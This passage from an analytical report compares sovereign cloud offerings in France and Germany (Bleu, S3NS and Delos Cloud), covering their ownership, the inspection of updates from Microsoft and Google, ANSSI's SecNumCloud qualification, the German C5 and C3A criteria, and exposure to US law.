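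Bleu began commercial activity on 15 January 2024, when it started preparing selected customers for migration. Capgemini and Orange expected the first services to go live from the end of that year and aimed for the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification in 2025. They missed that target, and ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later gave the first half of 2026 as the expected date.

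In the meantime Bleu passed Milestone 1, which is the second of ANSSI's four milestones despite its name. At this point ANSSI approves the methods, the audit firm and the timetable, according to *SecNumCloud*, in which Scaleway, another French cloud company, describes its own application. Passing the milestone does not show how the service will perform. Scaleway took about seven months to reach it after its application was accepted.

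SecNumCloud qualification normally takes a long time. Le Monde Informatique's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé* (1 December 2026) reports that Free Pro, the business arm of the French telecoms group iliad, worked for more than two years to qualify a single private cloud service. Bleu has a much larger catalogue to prepare, and it uses software that Microsoft wrote for its own global cloud.

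*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported on 22 October 2026 that Bleu had reached general availability with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. Bleu had been announced more than five years earlier. In May, Coumaros had said that Microsoft's products on Bleu offered customers functionality on a par with the public cloud. Several dozen services may be enough for a department that mainly needs email and documents, but one with complex Azure applications would need to check whether each component is available.

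### Does Bleu hold the qualification?

As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether Bleu has the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification, and the evidence suggests that it did not have it in mid-October. Coumaros described Bleu in May as an "ANSSI-certified environment", but the introduction to the same interview mentions only "alignment" with SecNumCloud, and the publisher belongs to one of Bleu's two owners. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026), published on 19 October, still called Bleu the "future" trusted cloud ("cloud de confiance"), a label that requires the qualification. The announcement of general availability a few days later does not confirm the qualification, which only ANSSI can grant.

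A ministry can ask Bleu for ANSSI's written qualification decision. The decision qualifying S3NS (ANSSI, 2025) named the service, the company providing it and the types of cloud service covered.

Customers would need to check which types of service a decision on Bleu covered. The S3NS decision covers rented servers and storage, platforms for developers, and containers, which are packaged applications that run on any suitable server. It does not list ready-to-use software, a category that includes Microsoft 365. If ANSSI qualified Bleu for the same three types, a ministry could build a sensitive application on Bleu's Azure but could not rely on the qualification for its email.

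A French government department that keeps its most sensitive data in Microsoft 365 under an exemption can argue for now that no compliant equivalent exists. If ANSSI qualified Microsoft 365 on Bleu, that argument would largely disappear, and the 18-month limit on exemptions would apply.

### Customers and scale

Coumaros names four customers that have publicly confirmed their relationship with Bleu: the electricity company EDF, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, the bank Crédit Mutuel, and Orange. None of them uses Bleu for everything. He describes the public sector as the largest source of demand for sovereign services but lists no ministries, perhaps because they have the strongest reasons to wait for the qualification.

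Orange Business, the group's corporate services arm, has announced the most detailed plan. It analysed more than 400 of its applications and intends to move 70% of its IT infrastructure to Bleu. Some applications from its most sensitive environments will go to Cloud Avenue, its own private cloud, while others move to Bleu. Keeping some of its most sensitive data outside Bleu is reasonable, but it makes Orange a weaker example for customers who want to move everything. The white paper's largest deployment by number of users is at an unnamed French banking group, which is replacing the older calling and messaging program Skype with Microsoft Teams on Bleu for 80,000 people.

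Some banks want Bleu as a backup. EU rules on digital resilience in finance require them to plan for the failure of a major supplier, and Coumaros says that moving from Azure to Bleu is much easier than moving to a different technology. Bleu would help if Microsoft's public cloud suffered a long outage. It would be less dependable if a US measure stopped Microsoft from supplying French customers, since that measure might also stop Microsoft from supplying Bleu.

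Bleu also hosts other companies' software. Snowflake, an American company that sells a data storage and analysis platform, announced on 15 October 2026 that it intended to offer the platform on Bleu. Customers who used it would depend on a second supplier under US jurisdiction, and would need to know whether Snowflake's engineers could access their data.

Orange and Capgemini told the Commission that they expected Bleu's share of a market for sovereign cloud services to reach at most a figure between 10% and 20% within five years. Cost may limit its growth. An unnamed competitor estimated that a non-European cloud company would have to invest billions of euros to meet ANSSI's criteria, transfer its technology to a joint venture and raise its prices by 20% to 60%. The competitor may have had reasons to exaggerate, but apart from the sums, the arrangement it described was very like Bleu's.

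### The charge of deeper dependence on Microsoft

Critics object that Bleu makes it easier for French institutions to stay with Microsoft. Coumaros advertises that customers keep the technology they know, without retraining their IT teams or disrupting their work. For anyone who wants the state to rely less on American software, this continuity is the problem, because it removes an occasion to consider alternatives. At an Assemblée nationale hearing on the work of the Cour des comptes, one argument was that software choices make users dependent on the publisher in practice, since migrations are long and costly. A 2016 law had encouraged government departments to use free software, which anyone may run and modify. An Assemblée nationale inquiry report describes dependence on Microsoft's operating systems and office software as widespread.

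Both parent companies also profit from Microsoft's popularity. Capgemini (2026) describes a partnership with Microsoft of more than two decades, and Orange Business says it has helped over 2,300 clients with Microsoft products. Neither has much commercial reason to encourage customers to leave Microsoft. Abilian, a French open-source software publisher with its own interest in the debate, gives Bleu full marks for keeping data in the EU but 50 out of 200 for the sovereignty of its AI services, because they rely on licensed models and foreign chips.

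Coumaros replies that complete independence is neither possible nor advisable. Even European cloud companies that claim the highest levels of sovereignty buy hardware from Asia or the United States, he says, and many use VMware, virtualization software owned by the American company Broadcom. He would keep dependence at an acceptable level and insist on full control only where it matters most. He thinks the demand for an entirely European product comes from the media and social networks rather than from the IT directors he meets.

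Coumaros is right that his European competitors also depend on American technology. The parliamentary inquiry lists VMware, Microsoft and Oracle as three American companies on which the supporting software relies. But Bleu depends more on Microsoft than a competitor does on VMware. A provider that lost VMware could move its customers' virtual servers to another product, at considerable expense, and keep selling the same service. If Bleu lost Microsoft, it would have no other source for the product it sells. Coumaros considers dependence unacceptable if a provider can halt a customer's operations at the press of a button. Bleu's separate data centres and staff rule out such a button, but Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates.

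The main alternative to Bleu for an organisation that has decided to keep Microsoft's software is to buy from Microsoft directly. Microsoft offers a version of Azure that runs on the customer's own premises, and it announced more AI features for this version in October 2026. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l’IA dans Azure en local*, considers these features useful for keeping services running but finds that they do not resolve the exposure to US law, and calls Bleu the only sovereign option. That judgement is fair for disclosure orders, provided that the separation works as Bleu describes. An organisation that also wants to be able to do without Microsoft would have to start replacing Microsoft's software, which would take years on Bleu or anywhere else.

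## S3NS: Google's cloud run by Thales

S3NS (pronounced "sense") does for Google's cloud roughly what Bleu does for Microsoft's, except that Google owns part of the company. Thales and Google presented the plan in October 2021. According to a summary by the consultancy Wavestone (2021), a new French company with data centres in the Paris region would act as an airlock where Thales audited Google's code, and Thales alone would manage the encryption keys. S3NS followed in 2022. Marc Darmon of Thales said it aimed to offer Google's power while meeting expectations about sovereignty, according to Piquard (2022) in Le Monde.

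Google is an American company and must respect American law, as Jai Haridas, its vice-president for sovereign cloud, told European customers in Brussels on 17 November 2026. This gives Google an obvious reason to let another company run its software. Bada (2026) reported Haridas's remark in *« Nous devons respecter les lois américaines »* and added that Google refers customers with the most sensitive data to S3NS.

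### Ownership

Thales controls S3NS, and Google holds a minority stake of uncertain size. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's report for the research firm Futurum, estimates the stake at about 20%. It cannot be much higher because of SecNumCloud's 24% cap.

Microsoft has only a licence agreement with Bleu, so ANSSI has no Microsoft shareholding to examine. With S3NS, it has to check Google's stake, its voting rights and the shareholders' agreements. Google also gains if S3NS grows in value, so it has a reason beyond licence fees to keep supplying the venture. If a US court asks for customer data, whether Google's staff or software can reach the data matters more than Google's stake, since a shareholder with a fifth of the votes does not run the company.

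Descriptions of S3NS's governance vary. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* calls the company "entirely controlled by Thales", which readers could easily take to mean sole ownership rather than control. Before the qualification, Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* described both Thales and Google as observers without voting rights. This probably refers to one particular committee, because Thales could not control S3NS without votes at shareholders' meetings.

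### An isolated copy of Google's cloud

PREMI3NS, the main S3NS service, runs on Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of Google's platform for independent local operators. Each installation, which Google Cloud calls a "universe", has its own servers, storage and network, separate from those of Google's public cloud. S3NS bills customers itself, and their consumption does not appear in Google's console. This helps meet SecNumCloud's rule on technical records, because a detailed usage bill would show when a public agency was active and roughly what it was doing.

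S3NS alone controls the systems that manage identity and permissions. These include the directory of users and administrators, the login system and the cryptographic roots of trust, which are the first keys in the chain that machines use to verify software and administrators. The roots of trust are more sensitive than the key to any one customer's disk, because anyone who held them could make the cloud accept a forged administrator. Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an online directory entry, lists three independent data centres in France. It also lists ANSSI-certified hardware security modules, which guard the keys and are made by S3NS's parent, Thales.

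Only S3NS employees run PREMI3NS. The company has nearly 200 staff in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Its security centre and a second one at Thales monitor for abnormal behaviour. Google provides a platform that combines logs from Google's software with logs from the security systems S3NS controls, so that S3NS can check what the software is doing.

Google's assurances about its employees' access differ slightly. Google writes on its product page that "standard" Google operators have no "direct" access. It promises zero physical and logical access by its personnel in the programme for its conference session *The S3NS universe*. Patience writes that Google has no technical means of reaching the data unilaterally. The more cautious versions would allow a Google engineer to look at a fault at S3NS's invitation, which SecNumCloud permits under supervision.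 A ministry could ask S3NS how often this happens and what the engineer sees.

PREMI3NS is separate from Google's network but exchanges files with it through a gateway that Google calls the Boundary Proxy. S3NS reviews and approves what passes through in either direction. Forrester therefore overstates this separation when it describes PREMI3NS as completely disconnected from the internet and the public cloud. Google sells a different, "air-gapped" product with no outside connection, aimed at intelligence and defence users.

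### One update, from release to production

When Google repairs a fault in its Cloud SQL managed database service, S3NS diverts the update bound for PREMI3NS to a quarantine environment, a second cloud that contains no customer data.

Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, says automated tools there open each binary (the compiled file that a machine runs), reverse-engineer the code to see what it does, and check it against a set of security criteria. S3NS then runs the new version and compares its behaviour with the previous version's. If nothing looks wrong, S3NS installs the new version in the environment that customers use.

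S3NS updates about five million system components a year, or one every six seconds. Its staff of fewer than 200 cannot read that much code and can study only what automated tools flag, so the quality of the inspection depends on those tools.

S3NS also has access to Google's source code. Google says that local operators build all components directly from source. If that were true of everything, S3NS would have no foreign binaries to inspect. Google makes the statement while describing the security-critical systems, so S3NS most likely compiles those itself and inspects the rest in binary form. Compiling gives better assurance, because S3NS then knows that the program it runs matches the source code it can read.

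Comparing versions helps S3NS detect a malicious addition, but not a hidden function that was already in the first version Google delivered. To find that, S3NS would have to rely on its source code audits or catch the function sending data out through the Boundary Proxy.

Inspection delays updates. In 2022 people spoke of a three-day gap between Google's public cloud and S3NS. Vuillard gives no current figure, and Forrester mentions only a "slight delay" for new features. Even a three-day delay to a security fix can leave systems open to attack. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told a parliamentary inquiry that attackers exploit a third of newly published software vulnerabilities on the day of publication, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). S3NS has to weigh the risk that a fix contains a hidden function against the risk of leaving a publicly known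 vulnerability open, and for most urgent fixes the second risk is surely greater.

New services take longer than repairs. Google first delivers the service to S3NS's infrastructure, a phase called "turnup". S3NS then trains its staff and assesses the service's security, and ANSSI has to qualify the addition before general release. Cyprien Falque, S3NS's chief executive, said in early 2026 that this used to take about six months and that he now expected about one, thanks to a faster procedure agreed with ANSSI. Patience warns that the delay could grow again as more complex services, especially AI, go through the process.

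### What ANSSI qualified

ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), no. 2057 of 17 December 2025, qualifies a service called "Cloud de confiance S3NS", provided by Thales Cloud Sécurisé, a company registered in Paris. S3NS is evidently the brand. The name PREMI3NS does not appear in the decision. A public buyer should make sure that its contract is with this company and for this service.

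The qualification is valid for three years, so it expires in December 2028 unless ANSSI renews it. ANSSI confirms that the service meets SecNumCloud 3.2 and also attests that it offers protection against non-European law, as the state's cloud doctrine recommends. A ministry needs that attestation to justify putting sensitive data on Google's software.

ANSSI attached few conditions to its decision. Thales Cloud Sécurisé must keep the commitments of the qualification process, including regular audits. The annex on conditions of use contains only a recommendation that customers follow the advice for them at the back of the SecNumCloud standard. The decision has no specific provisions on Google or on what happens if Google's updates stop, so only the general rules apply to S3NS on those points.

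The qualification covers infrastructure, platforms and containers, and according to Thales, ANSSI had never before qualified all three at once. The decision does not list individual products, but Thales counts more than twenty, including Compute Engine for virtual servers, Cloud SQL, Google Kubernetes Engine for running containers, and BigQuery for analysing large data sets. These are services that IT departments build on, so an agency that wants email and word processing would still have to look to Bleu or elsewhere.

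In March 2026 a second group of services was waiting for qualification, which S3NS expected by the middle of the year. It included virtual machines with confidential computing and a store for passwords and other secrets. The first customers of the qualified service therefore could not use confidential computing to hide data in memory from S3NS. Customers have to check the status of each product they need, because a product can be on the S3NS roadmap well before ANSSI has examined it.

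Both Patience and Forrester mention that S3NS had to meet 276 requirements. That is the total for SecNumCloud 3.2, across 15 chapters, and it applies to every candidate. Strubel has cited 1,200 control points for the same standard. The two figures are compatible if each requirement involves about four checks on average, which seems plausible because auditors work from a grid of checks for each requirement. Most of the requirements concern ordinary good practice in areas such as access control, cryptography, network security and business continuity. Only a handful, in section 19.6, deal with shareholders and foreign law, so neither figure is a good measure of how independent S3NS is of Google.

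### CRYPT3NS, the weaker offer

Before PREMI3NS was ready, S3NS sold Thales' controls on top of Google's ordinary cloud. It now offers this kind of service as CRYPT3NS, which is easy to confuse with PREMI3NS, the qualified service.

| | CRYPT3NS | PREMI3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Google's ordinary regions in France, Belgium and the Netherlands | Dedicated servers in France |
| Who administers the machines | Google | S3NS |
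| Who holds the encryption keys | S3NS, outside Google's infrastructure | S3NS |
| How updates arrive | Google installs them | S3NS inspects them first |
| SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification | No | Yes, since 17 December 2025 |

With CRYPT3NS, Google stores only encrypted data and has to request access from S3NS's key system whenever one of its services needs to read it. S3NS logs these requests and can refuse them. This helps protect files that nobody is working on, because if US authorities seized a copy of the disks, they could not read it without the keys.

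The protection weakens as soon as the customer uses the data, because the service works only if S3NS releases a readable copy to a machine that Google administers. S3NS might notice an unusual pattern in the log, but it would struggle to tell a customer's query from one that Google ran to comply with a warrant. Google also keeps the account records and operating logs, and it can switch the service off.

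Strubel told the inquiry that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act, and still less against a cut-off. The claim about the CLOUD Act is too broad for stored files, which encryption can protect, but most customers rent a cloud to process data, which usually has to be decrypted first.

### Latombe's complaint about early marketing

In July 2022 Philippe Latombe, whose 2026 report to the National Assembly is cited above, criticised S3NS in a written question to the government, *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*. He objected that S3NS already advertised itself as "Le Cloud de confiance pour la France". The government had reserved the label "cloud de confiance" for services with the SecNumCloud qualification, and S3NS did not expect its trusted cloud to be operational before the second half of 2024. In the meantime, he wrote, Thales and Google were encouraging customers to sign contracts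 for hosting on Google's ordinary cloud, without the guarantees of the label. He added that French hosts that already had the qualification were losing business to a service that was not yet available.

He also asked who owned the company. Thales and Google had announced a joint venture, but the company they had registered had €10,000 of capital and Thales as its only shareholder. He argued that the CLOUD Act would apply if Google controlled the company in practice.

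The government took eleven months to answer. It said that S3NS would have to meet the same criteria as any other candidate, listed the limits on non-EU shareholders, and noted that ANSSI was still waiting for a formal application. It did not say whether the advertising was misleading or answer Latombe's questions about backdoors and the three-day inspection period.

He turned out to be right about the marketing. ANSSI's decision came almost three and a half years after his question, and three months after the September 2025 date that S3NS's management had given that year. A customer that signed in 2022 for the label had to wait until the end of 2025 to get it.

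The suspicion of a hidden route for US intelligence is harder to settle. L'Informaticien (2022) asked whether Google and Microsoft were Trojan horses, and reported that Latombe had written to ANSSI and to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. S3NS replied that Google's role would essentially be to help the offer meet SecNumCloud, develop the catalogue and deliver functional updates. This was weak reassurance, since updates are the most obvious way to bring in a backdoor. The quarantine and the access to source code are a better answer. They cannot prove that no backdoor exists, but they make one riskier for Google to attempt, because S3NS might find it and the discovery would destroy the product.

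Strubel gave the most authoritative defence, testifying under oath on 30 April 2026 before an inquiry that Latombe chaired. He said that SecNumCloud gives the strongest guarantee currently available against extraterritorial law, both for S3NS and for providers that present themselves as purely European, since their products also contain American components. He added that a 5G supplier has to work directly on the mobile network, so the state must exclude some suppliers altogether, whereas a European company can run a foreign supplier's cloud software without giving the supplier access to the cloud.

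That is a good argument about access to data, but a weaker one about dependence. Strubel acknowledged that nobody has a solution for a general cut-off of American technology. Thales says it could keep its systems running for up to twelve months without Google's updates.

Hélène Bringer, the president of S3NS, called the service "sovereign-certified by the French government" in a 2026 statement published by Thales. By November she preferred "trusted" and conceded that S3NS is not sovereign in its hardware. Her later description fits better because ANSSI certified the service's protection against foreign law, not the origin of its chips.

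### Customers and prices

About thirty organisations tested PREMI3NS before the qualification. By November 2026 more than 130 customers had signed up, according to Bada. Publicly known customers include the insurers MGEN, Matmut and AG2R La Mondiale, the online bank Qonto, the holiday company Club Med and the electricity company EDF, which chose S3NS for strategic data and is also a Bleu customer. Le Monde Informatique's *G7 choisit le cloud SecNumCloud de S3NS* reports that the Paris taxi company G7 has also chosen S3NS.

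None of these is a ministry, although ministries are among the bodies that French law most clearly steers towards qualified clouds. Some private companies, however, buy PREMI3NS to reassure their public-sector clients. The temporary work agency Gojob did so, according to Journal du Net's *Pourquoi Gojob a choisi le cloud souverain de S3NS* (2026), and found the move easier because its staff already knew Google Cloud.

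The French quantum computing company Alice & Bob, which handles sensitive government-related data, began evaluating S3NS in mid-2025. By March 2026 it was running four of its roughly 15 internal services there, and it planned to finish the migration in early 2027. Its engineers found the transition fairly easy, but complained that the billing screens lacked detail and that S3NS rents out graphics processors for AI in groups of eight, which makes small jobs expensive.

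S3NS has outside demand, but its owner, Thales, is also an important customer and accounts for part of the early business. Thales uses PREMI3NS for its internal IT and sensitive engineering work, and it is the first client for at least two products that other software companies have brought to the platform. One comes from SAP, as EuropaWire reported, and the other from BlackLine, an American maker of accounting software, according to Begeek's *BlackLine fait son entrée sur le marché européen du cloud de confiance* (2026).

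OpenText has also joined the platform, and the American company ServiceNow joined in early December 2026. LeMagIT reports that Thales will manage the ServiceNow offering. This matters because ANSSI's decision covers the platform but not the applications that others install on it. If a US software company ran its own application on PREMI3NS, it might have the access to customer data that S3NS denies to Google.

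PREMI3NS reportedly costs 15% to 20% more than the same services on Google's public cloud. That is at or below the low end of the 20% to 60% premium that an unnamed competitor predicted for such an arrangement when the European Commission was examining Bleu. PREMI3NS also lacks some of Google's services and gets new ones later. For an insurer with a few sensitive databases, an extra 20% is probably modest. It is harder to justify for a company with large amounts of ordinary data and no legal duty to use a qualified cloud.

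### Germany

S3NS sells PREMI3NS outside France and already has customers there. Falque points out that SecNumCloud refers to Europe, not France, and he considers it a superset of other European qualifications. Regulators in other countries can disagree, and Thales has not relied on his view in Germany.

In May 2026 Thales and Google announced a separate German cloud, which Reuters (2026) described as operationally and legally independent from Google. A new German company will run it with staff in Germany. Thales (2026) calls the company a wholly owned subsidiary, so Google will apparently own no shares in it. Its ownership will therefore be more like Bleu's than S3NS's, and should not raise questions like Latombe's about Google's stake in S3NS.

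The new cloud uses the same technology as PREMI3NS and occupies three data centres near Berlin. Thales submitted the cloud's compliance file to the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, on 1 October 2026. Aviation Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud to launch a new sovereign* gave the end of 2026 as the target for general availability, but the certifications are not due until early 2027, so German agencies that need them may have to wait. cloudmagazin (2026), a German trade publication, calls the separation from Google a serious attempt but says the real test will come once the service is generally available.

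Thales also plans to link the two clouds so that a customer could recover in Germany from a disaster in France, or vice versa. SecNumCloud allows storage anywhere in the EU, but ANSSI qualified the service of Thales Cloud Sécurisé and not that of its German sister company. If a French ministry backed up sensitive data near Berlin, that copy would be outside the qualified service until ANSSI approved the German service too.

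## Delos Cloud and its predecessor: Microsoft's cloud for German public agencies

Delos Cloud is the second attempt to put a German company between Microsoft and its German customers. In the first, Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, Microsoft owned the machines and a German trustee controlled access to the data on them. Few customers wanted it, and Microsoft closed it in 2021, five years after it opened.

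### The T-Systems trusteeship

Microsoft announced Microsoft Cloud Deutschland in November 2015, while the Second Circuit was still considering the warrant for the Dublin emails. Azure opened in September 2016 in data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg, and Office 365, the forerunner of Microsoft 365, followed in January 2017. T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, was the trustee. Customers signed one contract with Microsoft for the service and another with T-Systems to protect their data.

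Microsoft's engineers had no standing access to customer data. If a hospital's database failed and a Microsoft engineer needed to look inside, the engineer had to ask T-Systems or the hospital for permission and give a reason. T-Systems could then open access for that task, watch the session and close the connection afterwards. It also controlled entry to the server rooms, so a Microsoft technician who came to replace a disk needed an escort. The two data centres copied data to each other over a private network, and Microsoft kept the service separate from its global cloud.

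Microsoft expected this arrangement to defeat US orders by taking the data out of its possession, custody or control. In the Dublin case, its staff in the United States could retrieve data from their desks, but in the German service they needed permission from the trustee, T-Systems, which had agreed to refuse unless the customer consented or German law required the handover. No US court is known to have tested this theory. A prosecutor could have argued that Microsoft still controlled the data in practice because it owned the servers and wrote the software on them. Deutsche Telekom, the trustee's parent, was also the main shareholder of T-Mobile US, so a US court would have had some leverage over it.

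The service failed for commercial reasons, as demand stayed low. It reportedly cost up to 25% more than Microsoft's ordinary European cloud and received new functions late or not at all. Office 365 customers in Germany could not use Teams, the chat and video program Microsoft was then promoting elsewhere. The isolation that customers were paying for also made it hard for companies with offices in several countries to connect their German accounts with the rest.

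On 31 August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the trustee cloud and announced ordinary Azure regions in Germany, without a trustee, which opened the following year. It said customers wanted more flexibility and closer links with its global cloud than an isolated service could offer. Existing customers kept receiving security fixes but no new services, and Microsoft shut the cloud down on 29 October 2021. The timing was bad for customers who had bought the service as legal protection, because Congress had passed the CLOUD Act five months before the 2018 announcement and those who stayed with Microsoft had to move to data centres that Microsoft ran itself.

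### From trustee to operator

The German government had begun looking for a replacement before the shutdown. In 2020 its IT council, which coordinates the ministries' computing, commissioned a project led by the finance and interior ministries to examine a "Microsoft Sovereign Cloud". Delos Cloud GmbH, which SAP founded and owns, came out of this project. Delos signed its final contracts with Microsoft and the IT company Arvato Systems in September 2024, according to its announcement *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024).

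Under these contracts, Delos owns the infrastructure, runs the platform and sells the licences. Microsoft supplies the technology and has no stake in Delos. Arvato Systems, part of the Bertelsmann media group, provides the staff who operate the platform day to day. Microsoft named Delos as the exclusive operator of its sovereign cloud in Germany, much as Bleu has an exclusive licence in France.

In Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, T-Systems had to stop Microsoft from looking at data on Microsoft's own servers. Delos owns its servers and decides when, if ever, to give Microsoft access to them. This makes it easier to argue that Microsoft doesn't possess or control the data. It also shifts the legal question to Delos's owner, SAP, over which US courts have some power because of its large American business.

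Delos offers federal, state and local authorities Azure, Microsoft 365 and SAP's business software, as well as other companies' products that meet the BSI's requirements. The platform can also run open-source software. DATAGROUP, a German IT company that resells the service, says it includes Teams, Exchange for email, SharePoint and OneDrive for files, and Azure services for infrastructure and business applications.

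### Staff and network

Delos promises that only German staff with security clearance will operate the platform. BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks* draws on SAP's announcements to describe the company's sites. The first operations centre, near Gütersloh, opened in September 2025 with more than 60 people. The second, near Leipzig, opened in January 2026 with 80 workplaces and round-the-clock shifts. Delos also has a security centre near Frankfurt and has planned a third operations centre there.

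Staff monitor and repair the cloud from these two operations centres. The customers' data sits in separate data centres, about which Delos has published much less. If a fire closes one operations centre, staff can carry on from the other, but this does not show that a ministry's files exist in two places. A customer would have to ask for evidence of a second copy.

According to adesso, a consultancy that partners with Delos, operations are physically separate from Microsoft, and Delos controls the telemetry, the technical reports that software sends back to its maker. Internet records partly support this. Delos announces its own blocks of addresses, nearly 295,000 of the older IPv4 type, and connects to the wider internet through a second network it owns. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, had suspected that agencies would have to use Microsoft's addresses. The government denied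 this in a reply printed in the Bundestag's *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung* (2024), and said agencies would connect from the federal government's own address range.

### Updates and keys

The government told the Bundestag that a cloud the size of Delos inevitably needs updates, which require a technical connection to Microsoft. The BSI and the federal agency responsible for the emergency services' digital radio set the security requirements for that connection, and the government's review covered the connection's design.

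Public descriptions of how Delos inspects the updates are much less detailed than S3NS's account of its quarantine environment. The government is also fairly relaxed about hidden functions in general. Federal IT contracts contain a "no-spy" clause, a promise by the contractor that a product has no backdoors. Asked how a reseller could promise this for Microsoft code it cannot read, the government replied that scanning tools can find malicious code before delivery. It conceded that the clause cannot prevent a breach and only makes the contractor liable, and it knew of no case in which anyone had paid a contractual penalty. A claim for damages afterwards is little help to a ministry worried about a US intelligence order, so most of the protection has to come from the checks at Delos's end of the link.

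D-Trust, a subsidiary of the state-owned Bundesdruckerei, issues the certificates that Delos uses to identify its servers and encrypt connections, according to BTW Media, so Delos does not depend on a foreign issuer for them. These certificates are separate from the keys that protect stored data. Lists of official meetings attached to the government's reply show that the BSI's president discussed Double Key Encryption with Microsoft in March 2024, in one case along with the status of Azure and Delos. This Microsoft feature encrypts a document with two keys, one in the cloud and one that the customer keeps, and both are needed to open it.

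Double Key Encryption would protect an agency's most sensitive documents from Delos as well as Microsoft, but the cloud could no longer search those documents or display them in a browser. An agency would sensibly use it for a small share of its files and trust Delos with the rest.

### If Microsoft has to stop

In November 2025 Delos signed two agreements for emergencies (Delos Cloud, 2025). One, with Bleu, covers technical and operational cooperation in large-scale crises in Europe. The other, with Microsoft, is meant to keep services going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe.

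BTW Media describes the Microsoft agreement as help for customers who lose Microsoft's ordinary cloud services. It is not a promise about Delos's own supply. To take on these customers, Delos would need spare capacity, the legal right to run the software for them and staff to move their accounts, all at short notice. Cooperation with Bleu helps if a data centre fails or an attacker gets in. It helps less if the US government stops Microsoft from supplying European operators, since both companies run the same Microsoft software.

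### C5 and the requirements for federal clouds

Germany has no single counterpart to SecNumCloud, so an agency assessing a cloud has to combine several sets of rules, each covering a different aspect.

The best known is C5, the BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*, which was first published in 2016 and revised in 2020. It covers standard information security topics such as access rights, encryption, incident handling and physical protection. A cloud company proves that it meets the criteria by hiring an independent auditor. According to the BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, the auditor works under ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for examining matters other than financial accounts. The auditor writes a report, which the customer is expected to read. The BSI does not approve the company or sign a decision.

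A new edition, C5:2026, will apply from June 2027. According to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*, it increases the number of key management controls from two to 14 and adds controls on patch management, containers and confidential computing. These changes would give a Delos customer more information about the keys than the current edition does.

C5 alone is not enough for a cloud that connects to federal networks. The BSI replaced its earlier "red lines" for such clouds with its Cloud Platform Requirements. Two central requirements are that the cloud processes all data of the German administration within Germany and that it can connect to the federal government's own networks. Connecting to those networks brings further obligations for the company running the cloud.

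Rules on official secrets add a third layer by requiring a German operating company and security-cleared German personnel, according to Delos Cloud. The company says its platform will be able to store and process classified material, but its announcement does not specify which of Germany's four classification grades this includes. The interior ministry and the BSI discussed the lowest grade, "for official use only", with Microsoft in March 2024, so the promise probably refers to that grade. It covers a great deal of routine government paperwork, but a secret intelligence assessment would need much stricter handling.

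In April 2026 the BSI published C3A (Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy), a catalogue of criteria for how far customers can control a cloud and do without outsiders, which C5 leaves open. In a text on the launch, the industry network Silicon Saxony (2026) uses the term "cyber dominance" for a manufacturer's ability to keep permanent access to its customers' systems and data. The criteria fall into six areas, including jurisdiction, supply chain and operating staff, and also cover continued operation after outside support stops. A provider has to meet C5 before a C3A assessment makes sense (cloudmagazin, 2026).

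C3A is not binding in itself. Customers choose the criteria that suit their own risks, as arc42's *C3A* notes, so two agencies can both ask for C3A and end up with different clouds. CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, says the catalogue offers no protection from US laws and cements dependence on the big technology companies, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*. CISPE's members compete with those companies and would gain from stricter rules. Still, because the criteria are optional, much depends on how firmly each buyer insists on them.

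### Why France does not accept C5

The difference between the German and French approaches became public after Amazon announced a "European Sovereign Cloud" in October 2023. The BSI's president welcomed it as a help to public bodies with high security needs. In *Lancement de l' « AWS European Sovereign Cloud »*, Latombe asked the French government for its view of her endorsement, given that Amazon would remain subject to the CLOUD Act and FISA. The government answered in April 2024 that her remarks bound neither France nor the EU, that the German scheme used a different system of evaluation, and that France had not recognised C5 as equivalent to SecNumCloud.

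The two standards part ways mainly on ownership and foreign law:

| | C5 (2020 edition) | SecNumCloud 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-European owners | No limit | At most 24% each and 39% together |
| Provider's seat | Any country, but the provider must disclose it | An EU member state |
| Foreign orders for data | The provider checks each request's legal basis and informs customers where the law allows | Non-EU suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining the data |
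| Location of data | The provider discloses it | The EU |
| Who examines the service | An auditor whom the provider hires | An evaluation centre, and then ANSSI decides |
| Outcome | A report for customers to assess | A qualification that ANSSI can withdraw |

An American company can therefore obtain a clean C5 report in its own name, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all done so. A customer learns from the report that the company would examine a US warrant properly before complying, whereas SecNumCloud is meant to ensure that a US company has nothing to hand over. The French refusal is sound given C5's purpose. The BSI wrote the catalogue for all cloud customers, including shops that rent a web server, and most of them have no reason to care who owns their provider.

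Comparing C5 with SecNumCloud is somewhat unfair to Germany, because a federal ministry that chose Delos would rely on all the layers together. The German rules are stricter in places. SecNumCloud lets an operator employ people of any nationality and store data anywhere in the EU, while Delos must use German staff and German data centres. Delos would probably pass the French ownership test too, because its owner, SAP, is a German company and no investor from outside the EU holds anything close to 24% of it. Whether Delos met the supplier clauses would depend on its link to Microsoft, as it does for Bleu.

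The French and German reviews still differ in who can rely on them. ANSSI's decision on S3NS is public, and any French hospital or insurer can cite it. The German review of Delos is a government project that addresses the government's own needs, so a town council in Bavaria has no qualification to look up and must rely on the federal government's decision or do its own checking. ANSSI and the BSI have tried to narrow the gap, and in a joint statement they committed to developing common frameworks for cloud sovereignty (ANSSI, 2025).

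### How far Delos had got by December 2026

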